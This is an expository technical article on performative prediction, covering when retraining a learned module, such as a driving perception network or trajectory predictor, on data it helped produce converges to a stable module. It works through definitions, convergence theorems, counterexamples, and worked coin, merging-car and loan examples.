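# Performative prediction and performative stability in coupled learned modules

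## How a deployed module changes the data it is judged on

Performative prediction is the part of machine learning theory that studies predictions that change what they predict. A bank that rates an applicant as risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, and the road fills up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave such cases a common mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2021, first released in 2020), and most of the theory since then has kept to social examples like these.

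The same feedback arises in machines. A self-driving car steers using the output of a neural network, the steering affects what the camera records next, and engineers later use those recordings to test and retrain the network. Here, a module is a learned component, such as a perception network or a trajectory predictor, whose output another component uses. If engineers keep retraining a module on data it helped to produce, does the module eventually stop changing, and if so, does it perform well?

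### A loop with a learned part

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) uses a car with a dashboard camera as its motivating example. A perception network estimates the car's position from each image, and a controller computes a steering command from the estimates so far. The car moves, and its new position determines the next image. If the network places the car 20 cm too far to the left, the controller steers right to correct an error that does not exist, and the next image comes from a spot the car would not have visited with a better network. This matters because the paper can bound the network's error only near the states in the training data, so its guarantee holds only while the controller keeps the car close to those states.

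A trajectory predictor forecasts where other road users will go. The planner acts on the forecast, and other drivers adjust to what they see the car do. The motion that the predictor was supposed to forecast is therefore partly a response to the forecast.

There are really two loops here. The fast one runs through sensor, module, controller and vehicle many times a second. The slow one runs through deployment, data collection and retraining, and may take weeks. Both have a notion of stability, and the two are easy to confuse:

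- Closed-loop stability belongs to the fast loop. It means that the physical state stays bounded or returns to its target while one fixed module runs.
- Performative stability belongs to the slow loop. It means that retraining a module on the data it produces would leave the module unchanged.

Stable driving and performative stability do not imply each other. A car can hold its lane perfectly while every retraining changes its network's weights. Retraining can also leave the network unchanged even though the car drifts off the road on every run, as long as that network is the best fit to the images from those runs.

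### What a held-out test set measures

Engineers normally test a module on recordings they have kept out of training. In this open-loop test, the module makes predictions, but they don't affect the driving. The recordings come from a human driver or a car running an older module, so the score measures how well the new module handles situations created by their driving. The engineers want to know how well it handles the situations its own predictions would lead to.

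The best evidence on the size of the difference comes from driving simulators. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained predictors on recordings from one simulator, then used eight of them to guide a car in the same simulator with two different planners. Prediction error on the recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance, a combined score for safety, speed and smoothness, but prediction error during the drives correlated strongly. They attribute this mismatch to a "dynamics gap". Different predictors make the car behave differently and other road users respond, so the movements to be predicted change with the predictor. By their calculation, this gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70.3% with the more sophisticated one.

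Those percentages are changes in a correlation coefficient over eight predictors, not exclusive shares. With the simpler planner, scoring several candidate trajectories instead of one moves the coefficient almost as far as the dynamics gap does (0.70 against 0.77, out of a total of 1.00), so the two explanations overlap. The direction of the effect seems reliable, at least in simulation, but the exact share does not.

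A second experiment shows how hard it is to isolate the feedback. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, measured the same predictors in three settings. One of them, Wayformer, had an average error (counting the best of six forecasts) of 0.50 m on held-out data from its training sources, 0.57 m on recordings from a dataset it had not trained on, and 0.87 m while it guided a simulated car through 50 interactive scenes from that dataset. The researchers attribute the last increase mainly to the scenes, which they chose for being difficult, and say the planner's influence may have added to it. The other vehicles also replayed their recorded motion, so they could not react to the car.

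Held-out scores still have some value. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites a Waymo team's finding that, within a single family of architectures, open-loop loss and failure rates in closed-loop driving follow a power law. The relation does not hold between families, where it would be most useful to an engineer choosing between two designs.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) reports that continual retraining on fresh data was not enough for robots that help a person unasked. One method it compared keeps learning in order to follow changes in the user's habits, but it still scored poorly once the robot's own actions had changed what the user did. The paper conjectures that this happened because the method ignored the robot's wrong actions, which made its training data even less like what the robot met in use.

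### The definitions

The vector θ denotes the parameters of a module, such as the weights of a network. A data point z = (x, y) consists of an input x and the correct outcome y, and the loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a module with parameters θ does on that point.

The **distribution map** D assigns to each parameter setting θ the distribution D(θ) of data that appears once engineers deploy the module with those parameters. For a car, D covers the whole fast loop of controller, vehicle, road and other drivers. Replacing the controller therefore changes D, even if the module stays the same.

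**Performative risk** is a module's expected loss on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

**Decoupled risk** is the expected loss of one version, φ, on data produced by another version, θ:

DPR(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In this notation the trouble with held-out testing takes one line. The test estimates DPR(old, new), while the passengers live with PR(new).

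A module is **performatively stable** if no other module does better on the data that it produces:

θ_PS minimizes DPR(θ_PS, φ) over all φ.

It is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk of all candidates:

θ_PO minimizes PR(θ) over all θ.

Stability compares modules on the data produced by the deployed module, whereas optimality judges each module on the data its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that one can therefore check stability from a single deployment by collecting data, fitting the best module to them, and seeing whether it beats the one already running. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it generates never contradict it. Optimality cannot be checked this way, because data from one deployment generally do not show how another module would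 perform if it were deployed.

**Repeated retraining** (the papers call it repeated risk minimization) means deploying a module, collecting the resulting data, fitting the best module to them and deploying that one:

θ_{t+1} minimizes DPR(θ_t, φ) over all φ.

Stable modules are exactly the fixed points of this procedure. The **retraining gain** is the factor by which one round of retraining multiplies the difference between two versions of the module. If its size is below 1, the versions get closer with each round and retraining converges.

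To say how strongly a module influences its data, one needs a distance between distributions. The framework uses the **Wasserstein-1 distance**, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand. The distance is the smallest average distance over which one must carry the sand to turn the first heap into the second:

W₁(P, Q) = the smallest possible E‖z − z′‖ over all ways of pairing z from P with z′ from Q.

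If every car on a road drives 2 m/s faster than before, the distribution of speeds has moved by exactly 2. The **sensitivity** ε is the most the data distribution can move, in this distance, per unit change in the parameters:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

When ε = 0, the module has no influence on the data, and the problem reduces to ordinary machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if ε is small enough relative to the curvature of the loss. Defining ε in terms of changes in weights is awkward for neural networks, because a controller receives only the network's outputs, and two networks with very different weights can produce the same outputs and hence the same data.

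The definitions apply to a control loop unchanged, but they assume that the same module always produces the same distribution, whatever ran before it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that this presupposes an environment that has finished reacting, which may take hours for traffic adapting to a navigation service and years for loan applicants adapting to a credit model. The basic distribution map also leaves out changes unrelated to the module, such as snow or a new road layout. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the framework to cover both sources of change. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers instead write down a formula for the map or add one to an ordinary dataset.

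### The debt to social science

The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that performs an action instead of describing something, such as saying "I promise" to make a promise. Researchers in economics and finance adopted the idea to describe market models that change the market.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem of predictions that change their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published prediction could still come true. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome after the prediction ŷ is published, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the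 prediction at that point comes true after publication. A performatively stable module applies the same idea to machine learning. The 2020 framework added a model that makes a separate prediction for each input, comes from a limited family, and may fit none of the data perfectly. This imperfect fit is one reason a stable module need not be optimal.

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts even when that outcome is a natural event, although Morgenstern thought this difficulty was limited to forecasts about society. In a control loop, for example, a camera image is a natural event, but it depends on where the controller moves the camera.

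### A biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads (Y = 1) with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The module forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between forecast and result. The number μ sets how much X affects the probability of heads regardless of the forecast, and ε sets how strongly the forecast shifts that probability. For this coin, ε is also the sensitivity defined above.

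Multiplying out the square gives the decoupled risk:

DPR(θ, φ) = 1/4 − 2φ(μ + εθ) + φ².

The φ that minimizes this is μ + εθ, so each round of retraining replaces θ by μ + εθ. The rule leaves θ unchanged at θ = μ/(1 − ε), the stable module. Setting φ = θ gives the performative risk, PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), the optimal module. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2 the numbers are these:

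| Module | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Actual chance of heads | Risk on data with no feedback | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without feedback | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.210 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2125 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.228 | 0.183 |

The modules rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. An engineer using a held-out set collected before any deployment would pick θ = 0.2 and reject θ = 0.333, but θ = 0.2 performs worst of the three once deployed.

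The stable module forecasts a 0.75 chance of heads, which matches the coin's actual chance when that module is deployed. The optimal module forecasts 0.833 when the actual chance is 0.767. It still has a lower expected loss, because its higher forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Retraining moves the module away from this optimum, since the best fit to the data from θ = 0.333 is θ = 0.267.

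Retraining that starts from the module without feedback gives the values 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by 0.2, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002, so the retraining gain is 0.2.

These results depend on a positive ε, which makes forecasts partly self-fulfilling. When ε = −0.2, forecasts are partly self-defeating, and deploying the module with θ = 0.2 raises its risk from 0.210 to 0.226.

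### Shifts in inputs and shifts in outcomes

D(θ) describes inputs and outcomes together, and as *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) makes explicit, a module can influence either. One can split the distribution in two:

D(θ) = P_θ(x) · P_θ(y | x).

An input shift changes the first factor, how often each input occurs, while an outcome shift changes the second, how likely each outcome is for a given input. The examples of the coin and the bank whose interest rates cause defaults both show pure outcome shifts. Applicants produce an input shift when they rearrange their finances to score better on a credit model but their real risk stays the same.

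In a control loop, the shifts that affect perception are mostly shifts in its inputs. The controller takes the car to different places, so the camera records different images, but optics determines how an image relates to the car's position. For behaviour prediction, both the inputs and their relation to the outcomes can shift. The car reaches different situations, and other drivers behave differently even in the same situation because the car acts differently. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) apply the framework of Perdomo and colleagues to robot planning and call the reaction of other agents "endogenous distribution shift". They distinguish it from earlier work on perception, in which the robot's own states shift but its surroundings stay static.

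Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that under squared loss a pure input shift does not change the best predictor if the family of models is rich enough. The best forecast for a given input is the average outcome for that input, however often that input occurs. The measured error can still change, because the module may receive difficult inputs more often, but retraining on unlimited data would return the same module.

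That is encouraging for perception, but the result depends on two conditions that are often hard to meet in control loops. First, the model family must be able to fit every input separately, whereas a network of limited size trades accuracy on rare images for accuracy on common ones. Second, deployment must not produce inputs that were previously impossible, but a controller that drives the car onto the hard shoulder for the first time produces such inputs.

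Outcome shifts are worse for testing, because the old data misrepresent the new situation even where they are plentiful. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculate the extra error when the outcome moves in proportion to the prediction, with strength α. If the best module for data collected under one deployed model is evaluated under another, its extra error for squared loss is α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. The formula assumes random noise that the prediction does not affect. The coin example violates this assumption, which is how deployment could lower the risk there.

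Whether a change counts as an input shift or an outcome shift also depends on what the module receives. If a predictor receives only the other car's past motion, the same past motion now leads to a different future, because the predictor's own car is behaving differently. Adding the car's planned path to the inputs turns much of the outcome shift into an input shift, because the plans change but the relation between plan and response stays steady. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) does this with an explicit model of a human who responds to the robot's actions, so the forecast changes with every plan the robot considers. This approach requires knowing or learning how people respond to plans, including plans the car has never tried.

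### A merging car

A simpler example will serve for the rest of the argument. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not data. A car wants to merge onto a main road while another car approaches. A module forecasts the approaching car's speed as θ m/s. The planner acts on the forecast, the other driver responds to what the planner does, and the driver's mean speed becomes

10 + qθ m/s.

The 10 is the part of the speed that the forecast does not influence. The number q combines the planner's response to the forecast with the driver's response to the plan, and designing the planner to be more cautious can change it. Hardt analyses the same linear form, in which 10 corresponds to what he calls the stable signal.

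If engineers retrain the module to minimize squared error, the new forecast is the mean speed in the latest data, so each round replaces θ with 10 + qθ. Two versions that differ by 1 m/s differ by q m/s after one round. The number q is the retraining gain, and its absolute value is the sensitivity. For any q other than 1, the only stable forecast is 10/(1 − q).

Suppose that q = 0.5, so the stable forecast is 20 m/s, and that the old module forecast 16 m/s. The approaching cars then averaged 18 m/s, so the engineers retrain the module and obtain a forecast of 18. This equals the average speed in held-out recordings from the same period. After they deploy the new module, the cars average 19 m/s. The additional squared error is 1, which matches the formula of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, 0.5² × (18 − 16)².

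A positive q means that the forecast is partly self-fulfilling. If the module forecasts a fast car, the planner waits, and the driver sees a clear lane and keeps going. If it forecasts a slow one, the planner pulls out and the driver has to brake. A negative q means that the planner responds to a high forecast by accelerating hard into the gap, so the other driver slows down and the forecast proves too high. In either case, as long as the spread of speeds around the mean does not depend on θ, the stable forecast is also optimal in terms of forecast error, because the only error left is due to that spread.

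## When repeated retraining settles

Suppose q = −0.5 in the merging example, so forecasts are partly self-defeating. The engineers start with a forecast of 10 m/s. The approaching cars then average 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 m/s, and the retrained module forecasts 5 m/s. With this new forecast, the cars average 7.5 m/s. The next two rounds give 6.25 and 6.875 m/s, and the sequence approaches the stable forecast of 6.67 m/s.

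Each round of retraining lands on the opposite side of 6.67 m/s from the previous one, at half the distance. The first two versions, 10 and 5, are far apart, but six rounds bring the process within 0.1 m/s of its limit. It settles because the retraining gain, −0.5, is smaller than 1 in absolute value.

A real module has many parameters, and no single number q describes its influence. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining still settles if the sensitivity ε is small enough compared with two constants that describe the loss.

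### The convergence theorem

The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves. A loss is **γ-strongly convex** if it rises above each of its tangents at least as fast as a parabola with curvature γ:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖² for all z, θ and θ′.

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a larger γ makes the walls steeper.

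The constant β limits how fast the gradient can change. A loss is **β-jointly smooth** if the gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the parameters, and by at most β per unit change in the data:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Let G(θ) be the module that retraining returns after engineers have deployed θ. If the loss satisfies both conditions and the distribution map has sensitivity ε, then

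‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

The retraining gain is at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable module, and retraining converges to it at a linear rate from any starting point. After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the original distance.

Changing the parameters by 1 moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point then moves by at most the ratio εβ/γ. For the merging car with the loss ½(y − θ)², β and γ both equal 1 and ε is |q|, so the bound is exact.

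The gain also determines how many deployments the process needs. A forecast that starts 3.33 m/s from the stable value comes within 0.1 m/s after two deployments if the gain is 0.1, after six if it is 0.5, and after 34 if it is 0.9. Deployments are often scarcer than data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives the example of a large social media platform that might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers who can simulate the environment's response can run as many rounds of retraining as they like in the simulator. For a merging car, this would require simulated drivers who react to the car as real ones do.

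### Why it holds

The proof compares two deployed versions, θ and θ′. Let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the modules that retraining returns. Then a minimizes the risk F₁(φ) = DPR(θ, φ), and b minimizes F₂(φ) = DPR(θ′, φ).

1. Strong convexity applies to F₁ as well, because F₁ is an average of strongly convex losses. Using the inequality once from a and once from b, and adding the results, gives (b − a)·∇F₁(b) ≥ γ‖a − b‖². At the point b, in other words, the data from θ still pull the parameters back towards a, with a force of at least γ times the distance.

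2. Since b minimizes F₂, a small move from b towards a cannot lower F₂, so (b − a)·∇F₂(b) ≤ 0. Subtracting this from the previous inequality gives (b − a)·[∇F₁(b) − ∇F₂(b)] ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

3. The two gradients in the bracket are averages of the same function, ∇ℓ(z; b), over D(θ) and D(θ′). A theorem by Kantorovich and Rubinstein relates such averages to the earth mover's distance: if a function changes by at most K per unit change in z, its averages under two distributions differ by at most K times W₁. By joint smoothness, (b − a)·∇ℓ(z; b) changes by at most β‖a − b‖ per unit. By sensitivity, W₁ is at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. The left-hand side is therefore at most εβ‖a − b‖‖θ − θ′‖.

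4. Together these give γ‖a − b‖² ≤ εβ‖a − b‖‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ‖a − b‖ gives the bound.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a map that multiplies every distance by at most some constant below 1 has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any starting point.

The argument uses only the half of joint smoothness that concerns the data, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* states the theorem with that half alone. The only property of D that the argument uses is its sensitivity ε, so the theorem covers a control loop as well as a bank, although a value for ε is still missing for control loops.

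### What happens without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for every condition. In the one for strong convexity, a module has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is always y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. This loss is smooth and convex, but it is linear in θ, so it is not strongly convex. On the data produced by θ, a version of the module with parameter φ has risk εβθφ. If θ is positive, the best φ is −1. On the data from −1 the best φ is 1, and on the data from 1 it is −1, so retraining keeps alternating between the two.

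Retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever unless it starts at exactly 0, the stable point. A smaller ε makes the line less steep but does not stop the jumping, because the lowest point of any sloping line over an interval is at one end.

Adding the term (γ/2)θ² to the linear loss makes it quadratic. The best response to θ becomes −(εβ/γ)θ, as long as this lies within the interval, and its gain is exactly as large as the theorem allows. Engineers often add such a penalty on large parameters, known as regularization, for other reasons, but here it can bias the forecast. If the engineers in the merging example with q = −0.5 add ½θ² to the loss ½(y − θ)², the gain shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25, but the forecast settles at 4 m/s while the cars average 8 m/s.

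Smoothness matters because tiny shifts in the data can have large effects when the gradient jumps. The counterexample again has y = εθ, now with the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², where C is a large constant. The gradient of this loss jumps where yθ = −1. Starting from θ = 2, retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), which is −5 for ε = 0.1. A smaller ε makes the swings wider.

The distribution map can also be discontinuous, in which case no finite ε exists. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 when it is lower. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and no forecast is stable. A collision warning could produce the same pattern. Suppose the planner brakes when the forecast probability of a collision reaches 1/2, braking always prevents the collision, and a collision always happens if the planner does not brake. Any forecast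 of at least 1/2 is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. Outcomes in real traffic are less certain, but emergency braking often does depend on a threshold.

The limit on ε cannot be relaxed in general either, since retraining in the merging example stops settling when the gain reaches a magnitude of 1. A particular system may still settle when ε exceeds γ/β, because the limit is based on the case where each data point moves in the most harmful direction.

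### One gradient step per deployment

Finding the exact best fit in every round can be expensive. In **repeated gradient descent**, engineers instead take one step downhill on the latest data and deploy the result:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η E[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

Here η is the step size. The gradient is computed with the data held fixed, so it does not include how the data will change in response to the step.

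Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence to the unique stable module if η ≤ 2/(β + γ) and

ε < γ/[(β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)].

As the steps get smaller, this limit rises towards γ/(β + γ), which is still stricter than γ/β. The gap is an artefact of the original analysis, which left open whether it was real. When ε < γ/β, the gradients of any two versions, each taken on its own data, differ by at least (γ − εβ)‖θ − θ′‖ in the direction that separates the versions, so small enough steps bring the versions together. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, later work proved that gradient methods reach the stable module for the same range of ε as full retraining.

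In the merging example, each step multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by 1 − η(1 − q). With η = 0.5 and q = −0.5, this factor is 0.25, and the forecasts run 10, 7.5, 6.875, 6.72. They converge faster than under full retraining and never overshoot. With q = 0.5, the factor is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for full retraining. Partial steps therefore speed up convergence when forecasts are self-defeating and slow it when they are self-fulfilling. Both cases fall outside the original theorem's range, since its limit for η = 0.5 is about 0.29.

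### How much data each round needs

So far the engineers have known each distribution exactly. With a finite number of recordings, the fitted module differs from the ideal one by chance. For this case Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a distance δ from the stable module with probability 1 − p, and then stays about that close, if two conditions hold. The sensitivity must be below γ/(2β), half the earlier limit, and the number of data points in round t must be of the order

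(1/(εδ))^m · log(t/p),

where m is the number of dimensions of a data point.

The factor of two comes from how the proof handles sampling error. The proof requires enough recordings that their distribution is within εδ of the true one in earth mover's distance. While the module is more than δ from stability, this error is less than ε times the module's distance from stability, which is the bound on the real shift in the distribution. The sampling error and the real shift therefore add up to at most 2ε times that distance.

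The exponent m is the main obstacle. If εδ = 0.1, each additional dimension multiplies the required data by ten. Ignoring constants, the requirement is around 10¹¹ credit records if each has ten features and an outcome, and around 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ greyscale images if each is 100 by 100 pixels.

These numbers come from a proof that requires the recordings to reproduce the whole distribution, but retraining only needs them to give nearly the right fit. In the merging example, the fit is an average. If speeds vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, an average over 100 cars has a typical error of 0.2 m/s. With q = −0.5, errors carried over from earlier rounds raise the typical long-run distance from the stable forecast to only about 0.23 m/s.

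Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, show that ordinary stochastic methods, which update a module from small samples, find the stable module with little loss of efficiency. This is because the gradient error caused by the shift shrinks in proportion to the distance from the solution. They also modify these methods so that the number of deployments grows only logarithmically. For retraining itself, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a finite-sample guarantee for a procedure that randomizes over past versions.

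### A simulation with loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, chosen so that about 45% of the people had defaulted. Each record has ten features, and applicants in the simulation could change three of them: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans.

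The bank predicts default with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, plus a penalty that makes the loss strongly convex. Applicants weigh a lower predicted risk against the cost of changing their features. Under the simulation's cost function, their best response is to replace the three features x_S with x_S − εθ_S, where θ_S are the classifier's weights on those features. A larger ε means the features are easier to change, and ε is also an upper bound on the sensitivity. Changing the features doesn't affect whether a person defaults, so the simulation contains a pure input shift.

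Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was too large. Gradient descent did the same, but more slowly. In a version with only two features, both of which could change, the classifier oscillated when ε was large and converged to a stable point near the optimum when ε was small.

The theorem's threshold poorly predicted where convergence ended. The penalty gave γ = 1000/18,357 ≈ 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the limit on ε, γ/β, was at most 0.027. Of the values the researchers tried, only ε = 0.01 met it. None met the condition for gradient descent, which still converged for small values. A module that meets the condition is certain to settle, but one that fails it may settle too, and the simulation provides no rule for predicting whether it will. The simulation also doesn't test whether real applicants respond smoothly, because it uses a formula for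 their response.

### Conditions on predictions instead of weights

A neural network violates the theorem's assumption that the loss is strongly convex, even without feedback. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. If the loss has a minimum at weights that treat the two units differently, it has another at the swapped weights, whereas a strongly convex loss has only one minimum.

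The loss is usually much simpler as a function of the network's output. Squared error is a parabola in the prediction, however tangled its dependence on the weights. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore write the distribution map as D(f), where f is the function that the network computes. Two networks with the same outputs now count as the same module, which suits a control loop. Their theorem has four conditions:

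- The data respond gradually to the predictions: χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖². Here ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the predictions on a base distribution, the data from before any deployment. The χ² divergence is the average squared relative difference between two probability densities.
- Deployment must not make important inputs too rare. The average squared difference between two networks on the base distribution may be at most C times the same average on the data from any deployed network.
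- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the prediction.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction has a size of at most M.

Under these conditions, one round of retraining multiplies the difference between two prediction functions by at most √(Cε)·M/γ. The proof resembles the original. Strong convexity again bounds the distance between the two new modules from one side, the χ² condition bounds it from the other, and C converts between averages over different distributions. If √(Cε)·M/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable prediction function, although many sets of weights may compute it.

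This version requires the family to contain every weighted average of any two of its functions, and networks of a fixed size do not satisfy this. A second version covers them for squared error, provided that for every distribution that arises, some network comes within a distance κ of the best possible predictor. The factor doubles, and retraining converges to a neighbourhood of the stable predictor whose size is proportional to κ.

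The χ² divergence can be much larger than the earth mover's distance for the same change in a distribution. Suppose that approaching cars' speeds follow a normal distribution and all rise by 1 m/s. The earth mover's distance is 1 m/s whatever the standard deviation. The χ² divergence is 0.28 if the standard deviation is 2 m/s, but 72 billion if it is 0.2 m/s, because the old and new distributions then hardly overlap. For distributions that do not overlap at all, the χ² divergence is infinite.

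Mofakhami and colleagues show that the stricter measure is necessary by constructing a case in which the data move only slightly in earth mover's distance and all the other conditions hold, yet retraining alternates between two modules forever. This can happen because their theorem no longer assumes a limit on how quickly the loss changes from one input to the next, so a small movement of the inputs can greatly change the best fit.

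The experiments used the same credit data and a network with one hidden layer of six units. The bank rejects an applicant with probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, where predictions are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 − δ. A rejected applicant returns with the changeable features of another person chosen at random. When δ is large, the bank rejects nearly everyone whatever the network predicts, so the predictions have little influence on the data.

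For this procedure, the factor in the second version of the theorem is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.22 for δ = 0.9 and 0.86 for δ = 0.7. Retraining converged in both cases, as predicted, and also with hidden layers of 8, 16 and 32 units. The researchers also tried δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, where the factor is 3 and 18 and the theorem does not guarantee convergence, and found convergence harder with smaller δ. They interpret the stable network as relying less on the changeable features, because retraining keeps pairing the same outcome with new random values of those features.

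### What a perception network would still break

These experiments describe each person with a dozen numbers, and the reaction they model only reshuffles existing values. A camera network in a moving car would violate several of the conditions.

The most serious requirement is shared support, because the χ² divergence is finite only if every deployed network can lead to the same inputs. This fails when a new network drives the car onto the hard shoulder for the first time, since the camera then records images that could not have occurred under the old network. Random variation in the car's position can restore some overlap between old and new images, but only within the range of that variation.

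The constant C is likely to be large even where the images overlap. Suppose 5% of the base images come from the edge of the lane, but only 0.05% of the images a well-controlled car records do. If two versions of the network differ only on those images, C must be at least 100, which multiplies the factor by at least ten. Better control makes such images rarer, which raises C and makes the condition harder to meet.

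The sensitivity to predictions can also be large, because ‖f − f′‖ is an average. Two networks may agree on almost every frame but disagree on the one that shows a pedestrian. Their average difference is then tiny, but one car brakes, the other does not, and the recordings that follow differ greatly. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest studying sensitivity to decisions instead of predictions, but leave this to future work. In a control loop, the decisions are the steering and braking commands.

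Engineers usually train object detectors with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to that probability grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so no finite M exists unless engineers cap the network's confidence.

Hardt avoids some of these conditions by adding an assumption about the outcome to those under which a pure input shift leaves the best predictor unchanged. The added assumption is that the mean outcome for input x is s(x) + q(x)f(x), where s(x) does not depend on the deployed predictor f. Retraining then replaces f(x) with s(x) + q(x)f(x) at each input, and it converges at a linear rate if |q(x)| stays below some constant less than 1 for all x.

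For a network that estimates the car's position, q(x) is close to zero because the feedback mostly shifts its inputs, so retraining would settle after a single round. For a trajectory predictor, q(x) varies by situation. It might be near zero on an empty motorway and 0.5 at a busy junction, and the situations with the strongest feedback settle last. Hardt also lets s and q change over time. The influence of the first version still fades if the feedback stays weak, but the module may not settle. For instance, if the environment repeats every year, retraining settles into a yearly cycle.

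### Gradient training without convexity

Both of these approaches assume that each round finds the best possible fit. In *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, Li and Wai (2024) object that this requires solving a non-convex problem exactly each time, which gradient training does not generally achieve. They analyse stochastic gradient descent itself and assume that the loss is smooth but not necessarily convex. They also assume either that the loss changes gradually with the data and the shift is small in earth mover's distance, or that the loss is bounded and the shift is small in total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event).

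The tradeoff is a weaker goal than performative stability. A module is a **stationary performatively stable** solution if the gradient of its loss, averaged over the data it produces, is zero. Further gradient steps on those data then leave it unchanged on average. But it may not be the best fit to those data, because the gradient also vanishes at poor local minima and saddle points. Engineers who fine-tune such a network might see no change, while colleagues who train a new one from scratch on the same recordings get a better one. The first network was then not stable in the sense defined by Perdomo and colleagues, which requires the best fit.

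Li and Wai prove that deploying after every gradient step shrinks the squared norm of this gradient at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, down to a residual error proportional to ε and to the gradient noise. Taking several steps between deployments reduces the residual to the order of ε². Gradient noise matters more here than in ordinary training because each random step also changes the data for the next one.

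*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method whose residual is of the order ε² + ε⁴, whatever the noise. The method periodically computes the full gradient for the current version and uses it to correct the noisy steps that follow. The part of the gradient's squared size above the residual falls at a rate of 1/T, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many steps instead of a hundred. In experiments on four datasets, the method converged faster and more steadily than plain stochastic gradient descent. Some of the experiments trained image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). These images do not react to a classifier, so the researchers had to choose a rule to produce the shift.

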